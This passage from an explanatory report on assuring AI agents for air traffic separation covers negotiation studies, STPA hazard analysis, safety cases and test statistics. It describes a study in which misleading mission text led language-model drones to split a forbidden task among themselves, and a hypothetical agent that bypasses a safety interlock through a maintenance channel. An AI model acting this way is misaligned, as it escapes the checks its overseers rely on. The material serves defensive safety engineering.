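Hildebrandt also describes how separate conversations can come to rely on contradictory assumptions. Agents discussing a procedure may assume that a pump is available when those discussing alarms have already established that it isn't. Each conversation makes sense by itself, and a summary that combines them may hide the contradiction. Hildebrandt proposes comparing the conversations at regular intervals, but there may not be time for this when two aircraft are converging, even if there is in a nuclear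 plant.

False consensus is probably the hardest of the four to remove. If five copies of one model agree that B is level, they may all be making the same mistake, as several models did with the fire procedures in the cockpit tests. A reviewer agent running the same model may make it too. A fresh radar measurement is better evidence than agreement among any number of agents.

Hildebrandt recommends several agents only for work that divides naturally into separate parts. A single agent with good tools is usually easier to validate and supervise. If one agent is responsible for both A and B and its software records every clearance, it can't have conflicting information about which aircraft has been cleared to 36,000 feet.

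### Negotiating over a power grid

Sometimes several agents are needed because they belong to organisations with different goals. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, tested ways to settle conflicts between such agents on a simulated power grid. One agent's goal was to minimise cost by running diesel generators and discharging batteries when electricity was expensive. The other's was to keep reserves for an emergency by saving diesel and charging the batteries. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

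The agents settled the same conflict in three ways, with 20 trials of each. In direct negotiation, they exchanged offers. In the second method, a mediator agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. The third replaced the mediator with a fixed formula, which took a weighted average of the proposals:

compromise = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two agents' proposals. Each weight w is the distance from the agent's opening proposal to the last compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that compromise. An agent that has halved its distance gets a weight of 2, so moving toward the compromise increases an agent's weight.

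Poudel and colleagues scored each agent's outcome from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible):

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation came closest to the best achievable trade-offs, but its results varied most from trial to trial and were often lopsided. More structure made the results more consistent across trials and fairer within each one, but somewhat less efficient, which a safety engineer would usually accept.

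In the sample trials that Poudel and colleagues describe, the agents reached agreement in five rounds by negotiating directly and in nine with a mediator. With the fixed formula, they had not agreed after ten rounds because the reserve agent had almost stopped making concessions, so the software imposed its last weighted average.

Both the number of rounds and this default would cause problems in flight. At 3 seconds a reply, five rounds between two agents take 30 seconds. The chain before A's climb, ordinarily 45 seconds, would then take 72, just within the 78 available. Nine rounds with a mediator take 54 seconds even if the two agents always answer simultaneously, and A would start its climb 18 seconds late.

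Averaging the agents' proposals is a worse default for aircraft than for batteries, where the midpoint between two usable settings is also usable. Suppose aircraft A and B are at the same altitude. One agent proposes that A climb 1,000 feet while B stays level, and the other proposes that B climb 1,000 feet while A stays level. Either plan is safe, but under their average both aircraft climb 500 feet and remain at the same altitude. A default for aircraft has to be a complete plan that software has already checked.

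### Whether agents bargain rationally

Negotiation protocols often have mathematical guarantees, but these usually depend on participants acting in their own best interests. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested this assumption on two fairly small Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout.

In the first task, two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a combined value of 400. An even split looks fair but yields only 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

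When the agents had to use a fixed message format, they agreed in all 30 trials under every condition. In free conversation, they agreed in 93 per cent of trials for Llama 4 Scout and about 97 per cent for Llama 3.1, after a correction for agreements that the scoring software had missed. But the agreements were mediocre, capturing between 75 and 84 per cent of the maximum value on average, so some were barely better than an even split. Software that checked each message against the protocol made the results more consistent, especially for the smaller model.

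The second task was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays a price set by the other bids. Under this rule, a bidder can't gain by bidding anything other than its true value. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value still won every time, because the next-highest value was 65.

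A test that recorded only who won would have found no difference between the models. In air traffic, an agent might similarly overstate how urgently its aircraft needs a flight level, with no visible effect until two aircraft need the same one at once. Developers should test the agents' reports as well as the outcomes, and repeat the tests whenever they change the model.

In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in 1 of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to the test, which required identical answers in a strict format within six rounds. The result is weak evidence that language models in general cannot reach three-way agreement, and current models are much stronger than the two tested. Still, a sector with 20 aircraft could involve far more than three parties.

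### Negotiation with oversight in air traffic management

Other negotiation methods come with a proven limit on the number of rounds. Im, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, propose one for the managers of neighbouring sectors who have to agree on new routes for traffic. It uses no language models. Each agent is a program that calculates costs and picks the option with the highest profit:

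profit = value of a credit × (credits received − credits paid) − cost of the option

Agents trade credits to win support for the options they prefer. Each time an agent picks an option, that option becomes more expensive for that agent and more rewarding for the others. Trading continues until all agents pick the same option or no longer prefer one option over another.

Agents can settle on a plan that suits each of them but is poor for the airspace as a whole, so Im and colleagues add a central authority. After each negotiation, it checks whether any agent had to spend more credits than it holds. If so, the agents negotiate again, and this time their proposals must give more weight to the costs of those that overspent. The number of negotiations can't exceed

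κ × B, rounded up

where B is the largest difference in cost between any two options for any agent, and κ is a setting that the authority controls. If B is 20 and κ is 0.5, the process ends within ten negotiations. A smaller κ ends it sooner, while a larger one allows more guidance from the authority and can bring the result closer to the best overall plan.

The guarantee might not hold if language models replaced these programs, because the proof requires every agent to follow the rules and find its own cheapest option. Llama 3.1 did the equivalent in one auction out of 30. A language model could instead explain an airline's preferences and leave the bidding to the program.

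The limit is also on the number of negotiations rather than the time they take, so it would not help A and B. An agreed route still has to pass the separation checks, because the managers may all prefer a plan that puts two aircraft in the same place.

### When both aircraft climb

It may seem that negotiation is unnecessary if every agent is safe on its own. The encounter between A and B shows why that is false. This table gives their vertical separation in feet after each has finished its manoeuvre:

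| | B stays at 35,000 | B climbs to 36,000 | B descends to 34,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays at 35,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A climbs to 36,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| A descends to 34,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Suppose A's agent checks A's climb on the assumption that B stays level, and correctly finds 1,000 feet of separation. B's agent assumes that A stays level and also finds 1,000 feet. Both clearances pass their checks, and the aircraft meet at 36,000 feet.

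If both start climbing at 45 seconds, they level off at 105 seconds, less than 14 miles apart. They will lose separation 35 seconds later. B's fastest descent takes 30 of those seconds, which leaves 5 seconds for a new clearance and the pilots' response. Unless somebody noticed the conflict during the climb, the controller will be too late to prevent a loss of separation.

Separate checks are enough only if each one covers everything the other aircraft might be cleared to do:

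a is safe if separation(a, b) ≥ 1,000 feet for every b that the rules allow

If B is free to do anything, every row of the table contains a zero, so no row passes this test. A's agent can't solve this by being more careful, so some rule has to limit what B does. Once A has chosen to climb and B has received "Do Not Climb", the middle column no longer applies and A's row contains only 1,000 and 2,000. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction led to both aircraft descending, which is one of the combinations such a rule forbids.

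A message can get lost, so A should wait for B's acknowledgement before climbing. Another solution is a standing convention, such as allowing only the eastbound aircraft to climb in a head-on conflict. This needs no message, but it fails when aircraft C is already at 36,000 feet. The most general solution is to send every agent's instructions through one interlock that checks them together, including instructions that pilots have accepted but not yet carried out.

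All of these solutions require every agent to follow the same rules, which may not happen when several companies share the airspace. The drones trained with GRPO seemed to keep clear mainly of other drones running the same model.

### Monitoring a group when reports go missing

A monitor for the whole group can detect combinations of actions that checks on individual agents miss, if it receives the necessary data. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, using a simulation of three drones and a ground vehicle, all directed by language models. Misleading text in the mission data caused the models to divide a forbidden task among the vehicles. Each vehicle stayed within its own limits, but together they broke three rules for the group.

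The experiment compared separate monitors on each vehicle with two kinds of central monitor. The simpler central monitor relied only on the reports that arrived. The other also numbered the reports, so it could detect lost ones from gaps in the sequence, and used a clock at the base to detect when a vehicle had stopped sending them.

| Monitor | All reports arrive | One report lost | One vehicle silent |
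|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors | 0 of 3 violations found | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Central, ignores gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Central, tracks gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, and 1 "unknown" | 1 of 3, and 2 "unknown" |

Tracking missing reports prevented false all-clears but didn't uncover any more violations. The simpler monitor gave an all-clear for each of the three violations it missed. The monitor that tracks missing reports gives an all-clear only when its data are complete, but it reports a violation whenever it has the evidence for one, even if other reports are missing.

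Kekatos and colleagues found the same pattern in an airspace test. Three drones each had permission to enter a zone, but together they exceeded the number allowed inside at once. Across the same three conditions, the separate monitors gave three false all-clears, the simpler central monitor gave two, and the one that tracked gaps gave none.

The main tests assume that a vehicle may fall silent but never sends false reports, so they don't cover a faulty altimeter or a track with the wrong callsign. They also don't establish what to do after an "unknown" result. If B's agent stops reporting, the monitor can't confirm that B has no clearance to 36,000 feet, so the interlock should block A's climb. The fallback then needs a manoeuvre for A that is safe under every clearance B might be following.

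## Building the safety case

Premise checks, interlocks, timers and coordination rules each guard against a particular way A's climb can go wrong. Whether they are enough depends on what else can go wrong, so engineers begin a safety case with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can contribute to harm.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

Many older methods start with a broken part and work out what follows. They could easily miss two agents clearing A and B to the same level, because nothing has broken. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead starts with how the system is controlled. It grew out of safety researcher Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, which, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), holds that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control.

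Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, so "aircraft A and B are inside both separation minima" becomes "aircraft A and B must never be inside both separation minima at once". Next they draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up. For each command, they then ask how it could be unsafe and what could cause that.

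Hobbs and colleagues sort unsafe commands into four categories, which work like this for "A climb 1,000 feet":

| Category | Unsafe version | Possible cause | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when it shouldn't be | A climbs to 36,000 feet while B is climbing there too | Two agents check their clearances separately | An interlock that checks all instructions together |
| Not given | A stays at 35,000 feet and nobody moves B | The interlock keeps refusing the model's proposals | A timer that starts the fallback |
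| Too early or too late | A climbs before another aircraft has left 36,000 feet, or after the 78 seconds have passed | Old radar data, or a slow reply | A premise check and an expiry time |
| Too short or too long | A levels off at 35,800 feet, or climbs on through 36,000 | The pilots mishear the level | Monitoring until A is level |

A test that checks only the clearances an agent sends will not detect a clearance the agent should have sent but didn't. An interlock makes missing clearances more likely, since each refusal blocks a command. A refusal is itself a command, so engineers should analyse it under the same four categories. For instance, the interlock might refuse the only manoeuvre still available, or refuse a clearance after the transmitter has sent it.

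STPA produces requirements, not probabilities, and its results depend on how well the analysts know the traffic.

### STPA on a flight controller and on language-model tools

Hobbs and colleagues applied the method to a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. The design already had runtime assurance, but the analysis showed that it needed more signals between its parts. For example, the pilot needed to see the neural network's status and to know when the switch between the network and the pilot had stopped receiving commands.

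The analysis also showed that the software has to check the aircraft's starting positions before the test begins, because a monitor can't keep two aircraft apart if they are already too close when it takes over. By the same reasoning, a language-model agent shouldn't take over a sector if the fallback can no longer keep all the aircraft in it apart.

Another requirement is that if the monitor itself fails and can't produce a safe command, it must send an error signal that automatically gives control to the safety pilot. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, point out that aviation assurance already depends on this kind of handover from automation to a person. A sector run by an agent may have nobody ready to take over 20 aircraft at once, and then the safety case can't rely on a handover.

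The diagram places parties with more authority higher up, so two parties at the same level may mean that nobody has decided whose command prevails. This was the situation at Überlingen, where a controller and a collision avoidance system gave one crew opposite instructions.

Hobbs and colleagues studied a hypothetical test and didn't compare STPA with another method, so their work can't show how many hazards STPA misses. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for advanced AI. He found that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it alongside existing safety measures.

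*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that is built around a language model and carries out hazard analyses unrelated to aircraft. Most of the hazards the paper reports are in the software around the model. The tool could fail to log a call to the model, attribute two documents to different model versions without warning, or work under governing instructions that change between runs. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. Each hazard led to a constraint, and each resulting rule is tied to a specific point in the code.

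If a separation agent's prompt changes after testing, the test results are for a different system from the one in use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the related constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. Switching to a new model can violate this constraint even if the safeguards stay the same.

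### Setting out the argument

The hazard analysis gives engineers a list of dangers, and the safety case is the argument that the system controls each one. Many engineers draw this argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The diagram starts with a goal, which is a claim that can be true or false. A strategy explains how the claim breaks down into smaller goals, and each of these eventually rests on a "solution", a reference to evidence such as test results. Notes at the side give the setting and the assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

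A small argument for the agent that handles A and B might look like this in words:

- Top claim: during a trial, the agent does not raise the rate of losses of separation in its sector above an agreed limit.
- Setting: one en-route sector with up to 20 aircraft, radar that updates every 12 seconds, a fixed model and prompt, and a qualified controller on duty. The software stops consulting the model about a head-on conflict once the aircraft are within 44 miles of each other.
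- Assumptions: position errors stay within 0.25 miles, pilots begin a manoeuvre within 30 seconds, and the interlock receives every instruction that anyone gives.
- Strategy: argue that each protection controls the hazards assigned to it.

The next level has a claim for each protection. Beside each claim is a defeater, which is a reason to doubt it.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The premise check stops clearances based on false or outdated facts | Tests with deliberately altered traffic data | A premise that nobody listed |
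| The interlock stops clearances whose predicted path breaks a minimum | A proof of the separation test, and simulated encounters among three or more aircraft | A position error larger than 0.25 miles |
| The fallback starts early enough to separate the aircraft | Simulations with the model's server switched off | No free level within reach |
| Instructions from different parties are compatible | Tests in which two agents and a controller act at once | A spoken clearance that nobody entered into the software |

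Engineers can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the design, or narrow the setting so that the defeater no longer applies. Otherwise, someone with authority has to accept the remaining risk openly.

The assumption that pilots respond "within 30 seconds" already has a defeater. Some pilots in the Swedish traffic data took more than 60 seconds, so the assumption will sometimes be false. The case would be stronger with the claim that the software detects a late start and still has another manoeuvre available.

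The argument includes a controller but doesn't count the controller's approval as a protection, because there is little evidence of how many bad suggestions controllers catch. It doesn't count onboard collision avoidance either, since ICAO excludes it from the calculation.

### The Alan Turing Institute's case study

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, has published an outline of a similar argument. The institute has worked with the air navigation provider NATS and the University of Exeter on an agent that recommends turns and changes of level in simulated traffic over London. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical future trial in which this agent has passed a simulated version of controllers' basic training and advises a controller in one live sector.

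The agent is a small neural network with about 8,000 parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, not a language model. The top claim is that controllers, engineers and regulators can each understand the agent's behaviour well enough for their own purposes. This claim doesn't cover separation, so an agent could satisfy it and still lose separation.

The outline suggests four strategies:

- Examine how the reward formula shaped the agent's priorities, such as safety margins against keeping to the planned route.
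- Show through simulations and workload studies that explanations help the controller and don't become a distraction.
- Map in advance where the agent performs well, and alert the controller or return to manual control when live traffic falls outside that range.
- Show that the trial has clear responsibilities, conditions for stopping, and records of design decisions.

Monitoring and governance apply to a language-model agent almost unchanged, but the reward strategy doesn't, because a general-purpose model hasn't been trained with a reward formula for separation. The Turing agent also has a second network that estimates how well a situation will turn out, and a sudden drop in that estimate could warn the controller. Developers could ask a language model how confident it is, but the answer would come from the same model that may have misread the traffic.

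The case study leaves two hard questions open. The first is how well the agent, which learned from clean, complete data, would perform if live radar and flight plans had gaps or delays that neither it nor the controller noticed. The second is who could halt the trial, and on what grounds. Both would matter just as much for a language-model agent.

### Arguing from the model or from its protections

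A developer could argue that the language model itself is reliable, using its test results and an analysis of its errors. This argument would cover dangers that no other software checks, such as the model misreading a controller's instruction to avoid a storm. But the model has no specification to test it against, and a result for one version and prompt may not hold for another.

The alternative is to treat the model as untrusted and argue from the protections around it, as the small argument above does. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the way safety-critical industries manage human error. An organisation can respond to a mistake by blaming or retraining the person who made it, or by changing the system so that inevitable mistakes do less harm. For AI agents, the paper suggests limiting inputs and outputs to a specialised language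 that other software can check. It also suggests reviewing an agent's planned actions as a whole, because individually harmless steps can add up to a harmful result.

The comparison with people has limits. Bellay and colleagues say AI agents are often less stable than people, and they propose these controls as research topics without testing them. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes more often than two controllers would.

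"Untrusted" can't mean that the model's error rate is irrelevant, unless the protections are perfect. The average number of unsafe clearances that reach pilots each day is:

clearances a day × share that are unsafe × share of unsafe ones that the protections miss

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 clearances a day and the protections miss one unsafe clearance in 1,000. An unsafe clearance then gets through about every 1,000 days if one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, and about every 100 days if one in 100 is. If the developer assumes nothing about the model and allows for every proposal being unsafe, the safety case has to plan for about one a day.

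A practical safety case therefore needs both strategies. Developers can assume an error rate for the model much higher than the tests suggest, and put most of their effort into the protections. They can then check the assumption in service by counting how often the interlock refuses a proposal, although this count misses the unsafe proposals that the interlock wrongly passes.

### Reasons for caution

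*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives three reasons to doubt current attempts to assure AI. Developers often draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. They don't say clearly enough what risk is tolerable, and they lack a theory of learned behaviour that would let them predict what a model will do.

All three apply to the small argument. Its boundary leaves out the company that supplies the model, although a faulty update from that company could disable the agent in every sector at once. Its top claim refers to "an agreed limit" but does not specify who agreed to it. Nobody can explain how the model gets from the traffic picture to a clearance.

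Bloomfield and Rushby describe aviation's usual process in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Confirm that those requirements deal with the hazards.
6. Specify how the system works.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the safety case.

They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, the seventh step. They trace the failures to the fifth step, sometimes together with earlier ones. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the design did not address the danger of a fault in a single sensor. For A and B, this suggests that an unlisted premise is a bigger worry than a programming error in the interlock.

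Learned behaviour makes the sixth and seventh steps difficult. When engineers can only weakly assure a component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend pairing it with a strongly assured guard, and this advice supports the untrusted-model strategy. They object to correcting a model only by further training, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

The makers of general-purpose models also struggle with the first five steps, because they don't know how customers will use the model. The developer of a separation agent knows the sector, the aircraft and the minima, and so can do the hazard analysis that the model's maker can't.

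### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Companies and government institutes have begun to use safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues argue that these cases take their name from safety engineering but not enough of its method. Most focus on the decision to release a model, and their argument is that the model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, and testing is only part of the evidence.

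They also find limited hazard analysis and missing steps of reasoning. One published case claims that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. A separation case would have the same gap if it cited 119 resolved conflicts out of 120 as proof that an agent is safe, without explaining why those conflicts represent real traffic.

Some AI researchers object to safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt thinks they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could present one compelling argument, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence from the start of development until the system is retired. They blame the misunderstanding partly on the narrow safety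 cases that AI researchers have written so far.

Feakins and colleagues also concede that some of the earlier papers they criticise mention development and monitoring, and that one says its method could extend to decisions about training. They accept that the field is new and that the evaluations are rigorous within their scope.

Greenblatt's objection still has some force, because the organisation that writes a safety case usually wants approval. Safety engineers call a document that only confirms a decision already made "paper safety". Listing defeaters helps only if someone independent can add to the list and delay approval until the developer has answered them.

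### Three layers and a combined probability

An argument in words doesn't show how likely the whole system is to work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate this probability for language-model agents. Under its contract, each layer of protection delivers a stated guarantee with a certain probability if its assumption holds. That guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

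For A's climb, the layers would do roughly this:

- The user layer checks the plan against instructions and rules before it looks at the traffic. It might ask whether the agent may issue climbs at all.
- The operational layer checks that present conditions are ones for which engineers have approved the system, such as working radar and no more than 20 aircraft.
- The functional layer monitors the manoeuvre itself and corrects it if it becomes dangerous.

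Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs all three checks because the information it needs becomes available at different times. The rules are available before the agent observes anything, the state of the world is known only after it observes, and the actual path is known only during the movement. A single check would have to leave out some of this information or contain the same three stages.

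This is a good reason to check more than once, but the proposal fits voice control less well than its running example, a care-home robot whose movements software can correct continuously. A controller can't correct an airliner's path that way, so the functional layer has to rely mostly on the interlock's prediction before the clearance goes out, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that prediction.

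Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the three guarantees hold. The system is safe only if all three do. The chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the three failure probabilities, so

P(safe) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃)] = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the robot, which give a minimum of 0.77 whether or not the failures are related.

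If each of the separation agent's three layers worked 999 times in 1,000, the bound would be 0.997. At 1,000 clearances a day, that would allow an average of up to three unsafe ones. To guarantee no more than one unsafe clearance in a million, three equally reliable layers could each fail at most once in three million clearances.

The exact probability comes from multiplying each layer's success rate among the cases that the earlier layers handled correctly:

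P(safe) = p₁ × p₂ given 1 × p₃ given 1 and 2

With rates of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the product is 0.857. But these conditional rates are hard to estimate, because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. Bensalem and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved.

Another formula in the proposal does not give a true minimum. It adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, which raises the robot's figure from 0.77 to 0.83, but this overcounts the cases in which all three fail. The paper's own exact figure for the same inputs, which counts those cases correctly, is 0.826. The difference is small here, but a safety case can't rely on a minimum that may be higher than the true value.

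The proposal also covers only one agent, so it doesn't address the case in which A and B both climb.

### When two protections fail together

In the three-layer calculation, any one failure makes the system unsafe, so failures that coincide do less damage than the same number spread over different occasions. With backup protections, failures that coincide do more damage, because an unsafe clearance gets through only if all the protections miss it.

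Suppose the premise check misses 1 unsafe clearance in 100, and the interlock misses 1 in 1,000 when its position data are good. If the two fail independently, the probability that both miss the same clearance is

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that half of the premise check's failures come from bad position data, and that the same data always defeat the interlock. Both then fail on 0.5 per cent of unsafe clearances for that reason alone. In the other half of the premise check's failures, the data are good and the interlock still misses only 1 in 1,000:

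0.005 + 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.005005, or about 1 in 200

The protections fail together 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If the agent proposes one unsafe clearance a day, one gets through every 200 days on average instead of about every 270 years.

The interlock's overall failure rate is now about 1 in 170. Tests with good data would have found a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is accurate for those conditions but leaves out the bad data that causes most of the failures.

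A better interlock barely helps:

| Situation | Both protections fail |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half of the premise check's failures shared | 1 in 200 |
| The same, with an interlock ten times as good on correct data | 1 in 200 |
| The same as the second row, with an independent radar check that catches 9 in 10 cases of bad data | 1 in 2,000 |

The radar check is much more useful because it addresses the shared cause. Even so, the protections fail together 50 times as often as independent ones would.

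If just 1 in 1,000 of the premise check's failures had a cause that also defeated the interlock, the joint failure rate would double to about 1 in 50,000. A safety case that multiplies two failure rates therefore needs evidence of independence about as strong as its evidence for the rates.

Hazard analysis can help find these overlaps. Hobbs and colleagues listed 14 common causes before examining individual commands. Loss of satellite navigation could contribute to three of their six hazards, including loss of separation and leaving the permitted airspace.

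Bad data can also cause the model to make an unsafe proposal. Bad data will then be more common among unsafe proposals than in ordinary traffic, so engineers can't estimate the overlap from the radar's overall error rate alone.

### Events that reopen the case

A safety case applies to the system that engineers tested. It should list in advance the later events that would undermine part of its argument, and specify who may suspend the agent when one occurs.

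| Event | What it undermines | Before the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The assumed error rate and reply times | Repeat the model's tests and estimate both again |
| Someone changes the prompt | The link between the test results and the agent in use | Restore the tested prompt, or repeat the tests |
| The agent acts outside its authorised scope | The assumption that nothing bypasses the interlock | Find and close the route, and search for others |
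| The interlock refuses far more proposals than it did in testing | The assumed error rate, or the description of the traffic | Find out whether the model, the data or the sector has changed |

Bensalem and colleagues accept that changing the model means re-estimating all their probabilities, even if the contracts stay the same. If a safety case relies on the model's reliability, most of its evidence no longer applies after an update. More of the evidence still applies under the untrusted-model strategy, because the proof of the separation test doesn't depend on which model made the proposal. But the new model may be slower, make more unsafe proposals, or respond differently to a refusal.

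The developer also has to know when the model changes. The software should record the exact model and prompt versions with every proposal, and block clearances if either differs from the approved version. This check won't detect an update if the provider can alter the model without changing its version name. In that case, the developer needs a contractual guarantee against such changes or a copy of the model on its own computers.

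Prompt changes need the same approval process as changes to the interlock's code, even when they look too minor to reopen the safety case. Adding "keep replies short" might make the model omit the altitudes that the premise check needs, and rewording a rule might change which manoeuvre the model selects.

Exceeding authorised scope is more serious than an ordinary mistake, even if no aircraft comes close to another. Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe climb and the interlock blocks it. The protections have worked, and the safety case already allows for some errors of this kind. Now suppose the interlock refuses a safe climb, and the agent sends it to the pilots through a maintenance channel. The climb harms nobody, but the agent has bypassed the interlock, so every claim that relies on the interlock is in doubt.

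Telling the agent not to use that channel again would make the safety case depend on the model's obedience, which the untrusted-model strategy is supposed to avoid. The developer has to remove the agent's access to the channel and then look for other routes. A more capable model may find routes that its predecessor missed, so an update that improves the agent's clearances can weaken the safety case.

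Suspending the agent must also be safe, so the trial needs to limit traffic to a level the controller can manage alone, and the controller needs regular practice working without the agent. Otherwise, whoever has the authority to suspend the agent may be reluctant to do so.

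## Test evidence and aviation regulation

The safety case for A and B's sector claims that a trial won't raise the rate of losses of separation above an agreed limit. Developers would naturally support that claim by testing the agent and counting its failures. The lower the limit, the more testing they need, and failure rates as low as aviation's require an enormous amount.

### The rule of three

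Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A long run of successes would be surprising if p were large. Statisticians therefore set the 95 per cent upper bound at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

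p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, for example, the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. The same formula works for hours of operation.

Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10 million flight hours takes about 30 million flight hours without a failure. A sector with 20 aircraft accumulates 20 flight hours every hour, so one sector would need about 171 years of round-the-clock traffic.

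Any failure during the test makes it longer:

| Failures in the test | Upper bound on the failure rate | Flight hours needed to show less than 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78 million |

An agent repaired after a failure is a different system, so developers must restart its count of flight hours at zero. They must also restart the count after a model update. If the provider updates the model every six months, one sector can collect at most about 88,000 flight hours per version, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 29,000 flight hours.

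### What 119 out of 120 is worth

The 2024 agent failed once in 120 conflicts, so the upper bound is the value of p at which one failure or none would happen one time in twenty:

(1 − p)¹²⁰ + 120 × p × (1 − p)¹¹⁹ = 0.05

The best single estimate of the agent's failure rate is 1 in 120, but the upper bound is about 3.9 per cent, or 1 in 26. A perfect score would have lowered the bound only to 2.5 per cent. These figures are optimistic because the score of 119 came from the best of several configurations, and the conflicts were not a random sample of real traffic.

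To judge such a number, engineers need a target level of safety, the highest accident rate that the people responsible for an airspace will accept. A simple target for a new agent is the current rate that Katz and colleagues give, about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Showing that an agent meets this target by testing alone would take almost two billion flight hours without a collision, or about 11,000 years in one sector. The current rate also reflects help from onboard collision avoidance, which the agent can't rely on.

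The two rates have different units, failures per conflict and collisions per flight hour. If each aircraft met one conflict in every ten flight hours, a failure rate of 1 in 26 would mean one unresolved conflict every 260 flight hours. Most of these would not end in a collision, because other protections would act or the aircraft would miss each other by chance. But chance alone could not reduce one unresolved conflict per 260 hours to one collision per 650 million hours, so other protections would have to account for nearly all of the difference.

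### Simulated hours

Simulation is the obvious way to collect so many hours. A simulator running 200 times faster than real time would cover 171 years of traffic in about ten months.

A language-model agent would slow the simulation down. At 1,000 clearances a day and 3 seconds a reply, the model would need at least 50 minutes to handle one day of traffic, so a single copy could run at most about 29 times faster than real time. But developers could run many copies in parallel. The whole test would take about 62 million replies, which is expensive but possible.

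The harder problem is that simulated hours count only as far as the simulation resembles operations. Let q be the share of real flight hours that involve something the simulator leaves out. The real failure rate is then

(1 − q) × rate in simulated conditions + q × rate in the missing conditions

Suppose the simulation omits a condition that occurs in one of every 10,000 real flight hours, such as two aircraft with nearly identical callsigns, and the agent fails in one of every 100 such hours. The real failure rate is then at least one in a million flight hours. That is ten times the bound from 30 million simulated hours without a failure, and another 30 million hours in the same simulation would not reveal the difference.

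Developers therefore have to test the simulator as well as the agent. Project Bluebird, the research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has done some of this work. It built a digital twin, a simulation based on data from the real system. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), the twin uses historical and live data from NATS and varies aircraft performance. Kent and colleagues use it to develop Mallard.

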